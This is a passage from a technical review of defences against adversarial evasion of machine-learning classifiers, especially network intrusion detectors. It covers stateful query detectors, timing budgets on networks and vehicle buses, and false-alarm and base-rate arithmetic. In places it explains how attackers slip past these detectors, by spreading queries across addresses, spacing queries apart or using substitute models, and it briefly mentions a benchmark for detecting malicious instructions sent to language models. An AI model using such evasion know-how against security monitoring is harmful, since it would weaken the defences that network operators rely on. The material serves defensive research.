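Chen and colleagues designed their detector for an online image classifier that customers use through accounts. For each new image, it does the following:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns the image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
2. The detector measures the distance from this encoding to every encoding it has stored for the same account, and averages the $k$ smallest distances.
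3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The operator can then cancel the account and clear its history.
4. Otherwise, the detector stores the new encoding.

If $E$ is the encoder and $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th nearest stored input, the average is

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_{(j)})\|$$

The encoder learns from pairs. One kind of pair consists of an image and a slightly changed copy, with encodings $e_i$ and $e_p$; the other consists of two unrelated images, with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$. Training minimises

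$$L = \|e_i-e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\right)$$

The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the unrelated pair apart until the distance between them reaches $m$.

The same steps work on flows. Suppose each encoding has only two numbers, $k$ is 3 and the threshold is 0.05. A source has already sent flows A to E, and the table gives their distances from two possible new flows, X at (0.20, 0.50) and Y at (0.50, 0.50).

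| Stored flow | Encoding | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.23, 0.54) | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| B | (0.20, 0.53) | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| C | (0.24, 0.50) | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| D | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| E | (0.50, 0.90) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The three nearest distances from X average 0.04, so X raises an alarm. The average for Y is 0.28, so Y passes. If the source had sent only B, D and E, the average for X would be 0.38, so a single near-duplicate does not raise an alarm. A larger $k$ allows more chance near-duplicates without an alarm, but it delays the earliest possible alarm because the detector needs $k$ stored flows to compute the average.

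The memory needed to store past flows depends on the size of each flow's encoding. A network that carries 1,000 flows per second produces 86.4 million a day. Chen and colleagues propose encoding each flow as 256 numbers, which at two bytes per number takes about 44 GB for a day of traffic. Zhang and colleagues use three numbers per flow, which at four bytes per number takes about 1 GB, plus space for addresses and times. Limiting the number of flows stored per source makes the total depend on the number of sources rather than the volume of traffic. With the smaller encoding and a limit of 500 flows per source, 100,000 sources take about 600 MB. However, the stored history of a busy source may then cover only a few minutes.

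### Results on image classifiers

Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the training images if customers submitted them in random order. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed an average of 14,720 queries and raised 288 alarms, while the other needed 325,200 queries and raised 6,377. The detector clears its query history after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries, a limit that *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also describes. Both attacks triggered alarms at very close to this maximum rate. If the operator cancels an account at every alarm, an attacker would need nearly 300 accounts to produce one misclassified image, even with the attack that uses fewer queries.

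A persistent attacker may have that many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares queries across all accounts, which requires a much faster search. Comparing one large image with a million earlier ones, pixel by pixel, took the researchers 23 minutes. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values, computes a hash (a short code that is hard to reverse) for each overlapping stretch of pixels, and keeps a small set of these codes, such as 50, as a fingerprint. It treats two images that share enough codes as parts of an attack. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries, and the attacks that took longest to detect needed fewer than 40 on average. It rejects suspicious queries rather than banning accounts, so an honest customer loses one answer in a false alarm.

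Later research found that adaptive attacks could defeat such detectors by keeping their queries far enough apart, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports.

### Query detection for network flows

Zhang and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' method to network traffic, using the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. Their version keeps a separate history for each IP address and blacklists any address that triggers an alarm. The encoder is a neural network that outputs three numbers. They made its similar pairs by adding random noise to flows, with a standard deviation of 15% of each feature's value. The history holds 500 flows, $k$ is 200, and the threshold is 0.00157. The distances of 86.4% of the similar pairs and 10% of the dissimilar pairs fall below this threshold.

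For two-class intrusion models, the table compares the average number of queries per successful evasion with the average number at which the alarm went off. The comparison is approximate because the evasion figures come from the original models, while the alarm figures come from models that also had adversarial training.

| Attack | Queries per successful evasion | Query that raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
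| Pointwise | 357 | 201 |
| Opt-Attack | 9,496 | 207 |
| Boundary | 29,793 | 201 |
| HopSkipJump | 54,093 | 201 |
| NES | 94,905 | 201 |

With $k = 200$, the earliest possible alarm is at query 201. Opt-Attack took slightly longer to detect because it begins with a few dissimilar benign flows. The alarm came well before evasion for every attack except Pointwise. When the intrusion model also classified attacks by type, Pointwise needed only 146 queries on average against one of the networks, so some of its evasions must have succeeded before any alarm was possible.

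With adversarial training alone, the five attacks succeeded in about 17% of attempts on two-class models. Adding query detection lowered this to about 5%. On models that also name the type of attack, the average fell from about 13% to 5%. Most of the remaining successes needed only one query, so the intrusion model had already mislabelled the unaltered flow. Many of these flows were infiltration traffic, which the models often labelled benign. A query detector cannot correct such errors because they involve no probing.

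The experiments make probing easier than it would be on a real network. Zhang and colleagues submitted altered feature vectors to the models and returned each verdict to the attack. On a network, every query is a whole flow, and congestion changes its timing. These changes would make the responses less reliable for the attacker, but they would also scatter the encodings and might delay the alarm.

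The attacker's feedback is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker infers the IDS's verdict from whether the target replies, which works only if the IDS blocks traffic automatically. If it only sends alerts, this kind of probing would be pointless, and the query detector would have little to detect.

Unlike an image classifier, an intrusion model raises an alert whenever it labels an input "malicious". Even where blocking makes probing possible, an attacker who sends thousands of altered attacks will therefore probably trigger many alerts from the same address. An operator who blocks any address after a handful of alerts might stop the probing without storing encodings. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their detector with such a rule, so it is unclear how much the encoder adds.

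### Repetitive traffic

Users of an image classifier seldom submit nearly identical pictures. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. Ordinary network traffic is much more repetitive. A thermostat may send the same server a message of the same length every minute, and a monitoring program may open the same connection all day.

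Zhang and colleagues report no false positives, but they measured this on streams simulated from the training set. If they drew the flows in each stream at random from the whole dataset, each stream mixed traffic from many devices and was more varied than traffic from any one of them.

The detector could wrongly blacklist a device that sends only a few kinds of flow. Suppose all flows fall into ten equally common, tight clusters. Two random flows then share a cluster 10% of the time, which matches the share of dissimilar pairs below the detector's threshold. In a history of 500 random flows, a new flow has about 50 close neighbours, far fewer than the 200 needed to raise an alarm. But if a device sends only two kinds of flow in equal numbers, each new flow has about 250 close neighbours in a history of the same length, and the detector would blacklist the device. Real clusters are certainly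 less tidy, but the detector needs to be tested on the traffic of individual devices before the zero can count as a false-positive rate for a live network.

With a lower threshold, the detector would flag fewer of these devices, but it would also miss attackers' queries that are separated by smaller distances. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed this conflict mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of encoders. An operator could exempt known repetitive devices, but an intruder who took over one of them could then probe from it unobserved.

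### Shared and scattered addresses

Keeping a history for each address works best when each address belongs to one machine. But many offices and mobile networks put large numbers of users behind a single public address. If one user probes an outside server, blacklisting the address blocks everyone else who shares it.

The other users' traffic also makes the probes harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained their encoder to place dissimilar flows at least 0.5 apart. Even one neighbour at that distance adds $0.5/200 = 0.0025$ to the average, which exceeds the threshold of 0.00157. An alarm therefore requires practically all of the 200 nearest flows to be near-copies of the new one. Zhang and colleagues chose a history longer than $k$ to allow for a mixture of probes and other traffic, but if fewer than 40% of the last 500 flows from the address are probes, there are too few to trigger an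 alarm.

The opposite problem arises when one attacker uses many addresses. If the operator blacklists each address at its 201st query, the Boundary attack, which averages 29,793 queries, would use up about 148 addresses. An intruder who has compromised only one office computer would struggle to get that many, but someone who controls thousands of infected machines would have enough.

Pooling the query history of all sources would link the queries that an attacker spreads across them. *MalProtect* (2023), a query detector for malware classifiers, does this because attackers can open many accounts. When its memory is full, it discards only the oldest queries, while some other detectors erase everything. On a network, however, pooling also brings together more repetitive legitimate traffic. When a thousand computers download the same software update, their flows may resemble one another as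 closely as an attacker's queries do. Blacklight's milder response, which rejects a query without banning the customer who sent it, would not help much, because a device whose flows all look alike would lose nearly all of its connections.

### Attacks that need few queries or none

An attacker can avoid probing the target by training a substitute model and using it to prepare the altered traffic. The target's history then contains the finished evasion but no failed attempts. Chen and colleagues state that, by definition, their method cannot detect such attacks, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training, which can make prepared attacks less likely to succeed.

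This gap is more serious the more often an evasion prepared on one model also fools another. Li and colleagues regarded substitute-model attacks on image classifiers as the lesser threat, because fewer of them succeed and defences against them already existed. For two-class intrusion models, Zhang and colleagues found that between 22% and 70% of the flows that fooled one neural network also fooled another of a different design. For models that name the type of attack, the range was 30% to 90%. But all the networks were trained on the same data, which a real attacker would rarely have, so transfer to an unfamiliar target could be lower.

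Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini's *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (June 2025) reports that an isolation forest, a general anomaly detector that keeps no query history, caught only 16% of their adversarial traffic.

The attacker Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic gets no feedback, so has no reason to send thousands of similar queries. History-based detection is therefore most useful where a system blocks traffic automatically, each source has its own address, and ordinary traffic is varied enough for a series of nearly identical queries to stand out.

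## The time available for a decision

Every evasion detector needs time to reach a verdict. A query detector, for example, has to search a source's history for every new flow. Latency is the time from an input's arrival to its verdict, throughput is the number of inputs the detector can process per second, and worst-case time is the longest a verdict can take. High throughput does not guarantee low latency. If a graphics card checks 1,000 flows together in 100 milliseconds, it handles 10,000 flows a second, but each verdict still takes at least 100 milliseconds.

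The time available for a decision depends on what happens after the verdict. A passive monitor sends alerts to people, who take minutes to respond, so a few seconds of latency do little harm as long as the monitor processes traffic fast enough to avoid a growing backlog. An inline blocker either holds traffic until the verdict, which slows down every user, or lets it through while deciding, which gives an attacker that time to act. On a vehicle's internal network, short messages follow one another closely and some control the brakes, so the worst-case time matters as well as the average.

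### Where the time goes

The time from the start of an attack to the response is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{packets}} + T_{\text{features}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{detector}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

The total decision time includes waiting for enough packets, computing the features, running the intrusion model, running the evasion detector, and acting on the verdict. If the model and the detector run in parallel, only the slower of the two counts toward the total. Checking only the traffic that the model has labelled benign saves little on a typical network, because if the model flags 2% of flows, the detector still has to check the other 98%.

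The first term is often by far the largest. Bunzel and Siwakoti's detectors need 235 packets for each verdict, which takes 23.5 seconds at 10 packets a second. For comparison, the table uses the slowest, median and fastest flows from *NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026), which simulates a home network to test an intrusion detector for home gateways. The last row represents a rapid scan or flood.

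| Packets per second | Time to collect 235 packets |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 24 minutes |
| 4.68 | 50 seconds |
| 14.15 | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.24 seconds |

A window with a fixed number of packets therefore works well against fast attacks but gives slow ones plenty of time. Overlapping windows would help after the first 235 packets, because the detector could then produce a new verdict with each packet. But it would have to run 235 times as often, and a window with only a few altered packets might still look benign.

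NOS-Gate uses windows of fixed duration instead. Bilal and colleagues designed it to detect intrusions, rather than evasion itself, by attackers who reshape the timing of their packets to resemble that of a harmless device. It scores each flow every 250 milliseconds and acts only if at least three of the last eight windows raise an alarm. It can therefore act after three windows, or 0.75 seconds, at the earliest, and takes up to 2 seconds if the three alarms are spread over all eight. Scoring a window takes about 2.09 microseconds on average, so three windows need about 6 microseconds of computation, and even a processor ten times faster would not noticeably shorten the delay.

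Shorter windows would reduce the wait but contain fewer packets to measure. At the median rate in the simulation, a 250-millisecond window contains little more than one packet, and the gap between packets is undefined with fewer than two. NOS-Gate compensates by accumulating evidence across windows.

NOS-Gate also has a much longer delay at the start. It sets a separate threshold for each flow from about 2.4 hours of traffic that it treats as harmless, and it suppresses alarms until the threshold is set. Bilal and colleagues apply the same rule to newly observed flows, so a short attack over a new connection could finish before NOS-Gate can raise an alarm.

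### Features that arrive after the attack

Many intrusion models cannot classify a flow until it has ended. The CICIDS2017 records that Wang and colleagues used come from the program CICFlowMeter and include totals, such as duration and number of bytes, that nobody knows while the connection is open. If an intruder copies a file out of the network in 40 seconds, the record is complete after 40 seconds at the earliest. If the connection never closes properly, the program waits for a timeout. Even a detector that then needs only a fraction of a millisecond raises its alert after the file has been copied.

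A late verdict is more useful against attacks that consist of many connections. A system can recognise the first few flows of a port scan or a series of password guesses and then block the rest.

To block an attack that uses a single connection, the system has to compute features before the flow ends, for instance after its first 20 packets. Both the intrusion model and the evasion detector need training examples cut off at the same point. Otherwise, a detector trained on completed flows may flag the start of a long download as a strange short flow. The attacker can also behave normally for the first 20 packets. Checking again after 100 and 500 packets would make this harder, but a long flow would then need three checks instead of one.

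### The vehicle bus

A detector in a car has little to wait for, because each message arrives complete and contains most of the features. The rate at which messages arrive limits the time for each decision. Most cars use a controller area network (CAN), a shared wire on which control units take turns to send. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani derive the time per message from the average message length and the speed of the wire. At 112 bits per message and one million bits per second, a fully loaded high-speed CAN carries a message every 112 microseconds, or 8,929 a second. The low-speed version allows 896 microseconds per message. CAN FD, a newer version with longer messages and faster transmission, also allows 112 microseconds.

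OC-Score searches stored leaf lists, and Maverick replaces this search with an autoencoder. The table shows their prediction times in microseconds over ten runs.

| | CIC-IoV-2024 | HCRL-CAN-FD |
|---|---|---|
| OC-Score, average | 6,299 | 31,539 |
| OC-Score, maximum | 6,413 | 33,560 |
| Maverick, average | 74 | 56 |
| Maverick, maximum | 79 | 63 |

On a fully loaded high-speed CAN, another 56 messages arrive while OC-Score examines one. On CAN FD, about 280 arrive. Maverick is 85 times faster than OC-Score on the first dataset and more than 560 times faster on the second, and its average time is within the limit on both.

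The margin is smaller than it looks. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do not state whether Maverick's time includes the intrusion model's own prediction. Maverick needs to know which leaf a message reaches in each of 254 trees, and finding those leaves is most of the computation in a prediction. If the 74 microseconds include this step, the rest of the prediction adds little; otherwise, the step has to fit into the remaining 38 microseconds on high-speed CAN. The random forest came from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library in which a single call to a forest of this size usually takes milliseconds, mainly because of overhead. The 74 microseconds therefore probably either leave out that call or average it over many messages processed together, in which case they measure throughput rather than the latency of a single message.

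The maximum of 79 microseconds is probably not a worst-case time either. The ten runs differ by only a few microseconds, but an ordinary Windows laptop occasionally interrupts programs for much longer than that. The figures look like averages for whole runs, so 79 microseconds would be the average for the slowest run, not the time for the slowest message. The laptop also had an Intel i7 processor, and many vehicle controllers are slower. On a controller that took 1.5 times as long, Maverick would reach the limit on high-speed CAN even if its measured time already included everything. On low-speed CAN, the controller could take 12 times as long before Maverick reached the limit.

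An attacker can also shorten the time per message by flooding the network with CAN messages that carry no data. Each has only about 50 bits, so one could arrive about every 50 microseconds, which is less than Maverick's 74. A simple limit on the message rate would catch the flood, but an evasion attack sent during it might have to wait to be checked.

Every control unit on the wire receives the message at the same time as the detector, so even a verdict within 112 microseconds would not stop it. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani designed Maverick to fit an industry standard in which a sensor reports an event to a manager in the car, which filters it and forwards it to the manufacturer's security centre. The centre then decides on countermeasures. Reporting to the centre takes far longer than the check. For Maverick, "real time" therefore means keeping up with the traffic, as it does for a passive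 monitor, unless the manufacturer adds an automatic response inside the car.

### Random arrivals on a busy network

Wang and colleagues report that MANDA, which compares each input with known traffic and also runs a boundary test, takes around 0.26 milliseconds per input. One copy of the program on similar equipment could therefore check about 3,800 flows a second. A network with 10,000 flows a second would need $10{,}000 \times 0.00026 = 2.6$ copies, rounded up to three.

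Three workers would each be busy 86.7% of the time, and flows would sometimes have to queue because they do not arrive at even intervals. If flows arrive independently at random and every check takes the same time $s$, the average wait before the check is

$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time that the worker is busy. The table applies this formula to MANDA's 0.26 milliseconds.

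| Share of time busy | Average wait (ms) | Wait plus check (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 86.7% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 12.9 | 13.1 |

With three workers, a flow waits three times as long as the check itself takes. Real traffic comes in bursts, which would make the queues longer. A passive monitor can tolerate these delays, but an inline blocker needs spare capacity.

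Before relying on the 0.26-millisecond figure, an operator would need to know whether it includes the time to compute a flow's features from its packets and to run the intrusion model, once on the flow and again on each noisy copy for the boundary test. Wang and colleagues used a desktop processor and a powerful graphics card, which work fastest on many inputs at once, so the figure may be an average over a batch.

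The figure of 0.26 milliseconds seems to be only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues report it for the manifold test, the boundary test and the two combined, although the combination has to run both tests. They also report it for both NSL-KDD, which has about 126,000 training records, and CICIDS2017, which has about 1.9 million. If the manifold test compared each flow with every training record, it should be much slower on CICIDS2017. The test may use a fixed number of reference flows, or Wang and colleagues may have measured the time on only one of the datasets.

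The published figures for the layer-comparison method of Yun and colleagues are even harder to convert into time. The method needs 0.491 billion arithmetic operations per image and adds 1.49 times as many parameters as the image classifier it protects. BEYOND, another detector, relies on a large external network, needs 0.715 billion operations and adds 11.91 times as many parameters. Operation counts exclude the time a processor spends fetching data from memory, which can matter more for detectors that search stored examples. A typical intrusion model is also far smaller than these image classifiers, so the same design would need much less computation on traffic.

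### Moving work offline

Iceman checks each feature against intervals computed in advance, so it does not need to run a search when traffic arrives. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested it on four datasets and found it 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score, based on average prediction times over 100 runs. Maverick had a larger advantage over OC-Score, but its experiments used much bigger ensembles and mostly different data, so the two speedups are not directly comparable. GROOT, the forest trained to resist small changes, was consistently fast because it has no separate check to run.

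Both faster detectors take a long time to prepare. Computing Iceman's intervals took 33, 37, 132 and 155 minutes on the four datasets, and training Maverick took between 21 and 199 minutes without a graphics card.

The preparation has to be repeated whenever the intrusion model changes, because a retrained ensemble has different leaves and regions. An operator who retrains every night can probably spare three hours, but during that time the system has to either keep using the old model with its old detector or run the new model unprotected. OC-Score, by contrast, only has to store the leaf lists of the training flows, so it is ready soon after the model but slow on every message.

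### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast check on everything and a slow check only on the inputs that the fast one finds suspicious. If the fast check takes $T_1$, the slow one takes $T_2$, and a share $r$ of inputs goes on to the slow check, the average time per input is

$$\bar{T} = T_1 + r\,T_2$$

If Maverick checks every message on high-speed CAN and sends 5% of them to OC-Score, the average processing time per message is $74 + 0.05 \times 6{,}299 \approx 389$ microseconds, more than three times the 112-microsecond limit. To stay within the limit, the system could send at most 0.6% of messages to OC-Score. A second processor that ran only OC-Score could handle about 1.8%. On low-speed CAN, the average would be within the limit at 5%, but about seven messages would arrive while one went through both checks, so the system would need to store them.

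The share $r$ also rises during an attack, so a cascade that keeps up with normal traffic may fall behind when someone sends thousands of suspicious messages. An operator should plan for the $r$ expected during an attack. A cascade also misses any evasion that its first check passes as clean. It works best if the two checks look for different traces, but Maverick and OC-Score both examine leaf lists. For many detectors, a first check that rejects impossible feature values would need less computation.

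### Batching, faster searches and special hardware

Batching raises throughput because a graphics card can check many flows in little more time than one, but the first flow in a batch has to wait for the last to arrive. At 10,000 flows a second, a batch of 256 takes about 26 milliseconds to fill. If the card then needs 5 milliseconds to process the whole batch, a paper could report 0.02 milliseconds per flow even though the first flow waited about 31 milliseconds for its result. On a quiet network the batch might take minutes to fill, so the system also needs a time limit after which it processes whatever has arrived.

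Approximate search saves time by examining only the stored examples that are likely to be close. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tried it with Google's ScaNN, Meta's FAISS and Spotify's ANNOY, but rejected it because it caused false alarms. These are predictable, because when the program misses the nearest stored list and returns another, it overestimates the distance and makes a clean message look more suspicious. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms but let more evasions through.

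An exact search can also stop at the first stored list within the threshold, because OC-Score flags a message only if no list is that close. Most clean messages would then finish early with the same verdict, but an altered message would still require a full search. Keeping a tenth of the stored lists, which reduced accuracy only slightly in Devos and colleagues' tests on other data, might cut OC-Score's time from 6,299 microseconds to about 630. That would be fast enough for low-speed CAN but still more than five times too slow for high-speed CAN.

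The next table converts the running times into inputs per second for one worker.

| Method | What it checks | Time per input (µs) | Inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-Score, measured in 2025 | car message | 6,299–31,539 | 32–159 |
| MANDA, 2023 | completed flow | about 260 | about 3,800 |
| Maverick, 2025 | car message | 56–74 | 13,500–17,900 |
| NOS-Gate, 2026 | 250 ms of one flow | about 2.09 | about 478,000 |

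The inputs differ too much for a ranking. NOS-Gate has to score every active flow four times a second, so 478,000 inputs per second correspond to about 120,000 flows. This figure doesn't account for the time needed to compute the flows' features.

These measurements come from ordinary processors and, for MANDA, a graphics card. Special hardware could be much faster. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, so it can evaluate all the trees of an ensemble at once. A programmable switch forwards packets at full speed and applies a few simple table lookups to each one. It has little memory and generally cannot do the multiplications that a neural network needs, but it can compare numbers with fixed limits, which is all a decision tree requires.

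Iceman's intervals might suit such a switch, since each feature needs one lookup and the rest is addition. OC-Score's stored lists would probably need too much memory, and Maverick's autoencoder needs multiplication. Laptop timings do not show how these detectors would perform on a switch. A switch would also have to keep running totals for every open connection to compute flow features, and wait for the same packets as any other system.

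### When the detector falls behind

Suppose the network above has only two MANDA workers for its 10,000 flows a second. Together they can check about 7,700 a second, so the backlog grows by about 2,300 flows every second. After a minute, a new flow has to wait about 18 seconds. If the overload continues, the system will run out of memory, so the operator has to decide beforehand what happens to traffic that the system cannot check in time.

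Letting unchecked traffic pass keeps the network running, but an attacker can overload the evasion detector with harmless, easy-to-generate flows and hide evasive traffic among those that pass unchecked. If the intrusion model has enough capacity of its own, it still examines this traffic, and the network loses only the evasion detector's check.

If a detection system blocks traffic it has not had time to check, an attacker can flood it and cut off legitimate users, which is a denial-of-service attack. On a vehicle bus, blocking could stop a genuine braking message, so passing unchecked messages is usually safer.

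Sampling is a compromise in which the detector checks a random share $f$ of the flows. If it flags a share $t$ of the altered flows it examines, the chance that it catches at least one of $m$ altered flows is

$$1-(1-f\,t)^m$$

If the system checks a quarter of the flows and the detector has a true-positive rate of 90%, the chance of catching at least one altered flow is 22.5% when the attacker sends one and 92% when the attacker sends ten. This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. Ten flows altered in the same way may all escape, however many of them the detector examines. The system must also choose flows at random, because an attacker who knows that it checks every fourth flow can send the altered flows in between.

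Some detectors work poorly on sampled traffic. If a query detector that needs 201 similar flows from one source received only a quarter of them, it would not raise its alarm until about the 800th flow. A detector that measures the gaps between packets needs every packet of a flow, so the system should sample whole flows rather than individual packets.

A system can also respond to a flagged input with something milder than blocking. Devos and colleagues suggest that the model could make no prediction and leave the decision to a person or another rule. NOS-Gate lowers the suspicious flow's weight. Its gateway divides a busy connection among flows in proportion to their weights, so if two flows have equal weights and the gateway cuts one to a tenth, that flow's share of the capacity falls from half to one eleventh. The weight returns to normal after a set time unless new alarms extend the penalty,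 so a false alarm slows a device down without disconnecting it. In simulation this reduced the longest queueing delays, including those of harmless flows. But the lower weight has no effect while the connection has spare capacity, so an intruder who steals data slowly would hardly notice it.

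## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Even a mild penalty does harm if most of the penalized flows are benign. The fraction that is benign depends on the detector's true-positive rate $t$, its false-positive rate $f$, and the base rate $b$, which is the share of all traffic that is adversarial. Papers on evasion detectors usually report $t$ and $f$, but $b$ depends on the network.

### From detection rates to precision

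Of all flows, a share $bt$ is adversarial and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is clean and flagged. Precision, the share of flagged flows that are adversarial, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

If a network carries a million flows a day and 100 of them are adversarial, an evasion detector with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 98 adversarial flows and about 50,000 clean ones. Its precision is 0.2%, or one real evasion in every 511 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 1,670 hours to review one day's alarms.

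Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to intrusion detection as a whole. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the system detected every intrusion and flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, while raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of an intrusion detection system.

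The problem is worse for evasion detectors, because adversarial flows are only a fraction of all attacks. That fraction is unknown, and with so few documented cases, a base rate of 100 in a million may be too high for most networks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. The table reports it this way for two hypothetical detectors and for RLD, Bunzel and Siwakoti's detector, which checks where an autoencoder's error falls.

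| Adversarial flows per million | $t$ = 98%, $f$ = 5% | $t$ = 98%, $f$ = 0.1% | RLD: $t$ = 99.7%, $f$ = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 50% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 69% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 500,000 | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 adversarial flows in a million, RLD would raise about 51 false alarms a day, which one person could check. But that estimate is based on two false alarms among 39,058 clean windows. The 95% confidence interval for that count is 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to 6 to 185 false alarms a day and a precision of 94% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats windows as independent, although many came from the same device. For FPC, Bunzel and Siwakoti's other detector, one false alarm in 1,342 clean windows corresponds to 745 a day and a precision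 of 12%. The upper limit of the confidence interval is about 4,150 a day, with a precision of 2.3%.

By a common rule of thumb, a detector that flags none of $n$ clean flows could still have a true false-positive rate as high as $3/n$. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a researcher would need to test 300,000 independent clean flows without a false alarm. Iceman's smallest test had about 2,000 unaltered samples, so even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1,500 per million.

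### Why balanced tests look better

The tests of RLD, FPC, Iceman and Maverick all used equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs. This is reasonable because, at a base rate of one in 10,000, a researcher would need ten million flows to include 1,000 adversarial ones. A balanced test can measure $t$ and $f$ separately, and anyone can then apply the formula with a realistic base rate.

Precision, accuracy and F1 scores from such a test are misleading because they hold only when half of all traffic is adversarial. In the bottom row of the table, even the detector that raises 50,000 false alarms has a precision of 95%. Bunzel and Siwakoti report a precision of 99.99% for RLD, which is correct for their test set but falls to 66% in the example network. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision as a measure for rare events, but warns that it misleads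 when the test set contains too many of them. Tests that contain only attacks are even worse because, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* points out, precision is always 100% when there is no benign traffic to flag.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it averages over thresholds that no operator could use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives an example from another field, the detection of malicious instructions in text sent to language models. One detector ranked attacks above harmless text slightly better overall, but another was clearly better at false-positive rates below 10% (0.937 against 0.850 on a measure limited to that range). To exclude such thresholds, *Dos and Don'ts* recommends computing the AUC only up to a tolerable false-positive rate, which in the example network would be a small fraction of 1%.

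Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani recognised that evasions are rarer in practice than in their balanced test of Maverick. They varied the share of adversarial messages from 0% to 10% in steps of one percentage point and found that performance stayed consistent, though they give the figures only in their code repository. If they measured true-positive and false-positive rates, these should have stayed the same, since neither depends on the share of adversarial messages. Precision does depend on it, but the lowest share they tested above zero was 1%, a hundred times the base rate in the example.

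Car messages also arrive so fast that even a low false-positive rate produces many alarms. Maverick's false-positive rate on the HCRL-CAN-FD data averaged 0.1%, which would produce about nine false alarms a second, or 32,000 an hour, on a fully loaded bus carrying 8,929 messages a second. The published rate on CIC-IoV-2024 is 0.000, but it is rounded to three decimal places, so there could still be up to four false alarms a second at that load. To raise no more than one false alarm per hour of driving, Maverick would need a false-positive rate of about one in 32 million. The filter between the sensor and the manufacturer's security centre would have to remove nearly all of the alarms, but the experiments did not include it.

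### False alarms about real attacks

A false positive on an unaltered attack still leads the analyst to a real problem. If the evasion detector checks only traffic that the intrusion model labelled benign, it is also a problem the model missed. Flagging a software update wastes the analyst's time, and if the system blocks flagged traffic automatically, the computer doesn't get the update.

A single false-positive rate does not distinguish false alarms on benign flows from those on unaltered attacks. Suppose half of the clean flows in a test are attacks and half are benign. A detector that flags 10% of the unaltered attacks and 0.2% of the benign flows has a false-positive rate of 5.1%, and so does one that flags 0.2% of the attacks and 10% of the benign flows. On a network with a million flows a day, 1% of them attacks, the first detector flags about 2,000 benign flows a day and the second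 about 99,000. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for benign flows and unaltered attacks. The benign rate matters more to most operators.

### Setting the threshold

Most evasion detectors return a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The threshold is usually a percentile of the scores of clean flows. At the 95th percentile, as in MANDA's separate tests, 5% of similar clean flows will raise false alarms.

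An operator can instead start from the precision they need. Rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable false-positive rate for a precision $P$:

$$f = \frac{b\,t}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ must be about $bt$, which is slightly less than the base rate. In the example network, that means one in 10,000, so the threshold should be at about the 99.99th percentile. For nine in ten alarms to be real, $f$ must be one-ninth of that.

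A stricter threshold also misses more evasions, and published papers seldom report how many. On CICIDS2017, MANDA caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner flows at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but an operator cannot infer from this how many it would catch at a rate of 0.01%.

Setting a threshold at an extreme percentile also requires a lot of clean traffic. With 10,000 calibration flows, the 99.99th percentile is essentially the highest score, which may be high or low by chance. A threshold at that score flags 100 clean flows per million on average, but the true rate could easily be from 3 to 370 per million. With a million calibration flows and a threshold at the 100th highest score, the range narrows to about 80 to 120 per million.

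Setting the threshold at a percentile does not always produce the intended false-alarm rate. At the 99th percentile, FPC should have flagged about 13 clean test windows, but it flagged only one. The test windows may have been easier to reconstruct than the calibration windows. If the threshold worked as designed on another network, FPC would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million clean windows, and its precision in the example would fall from 12% to 1%.

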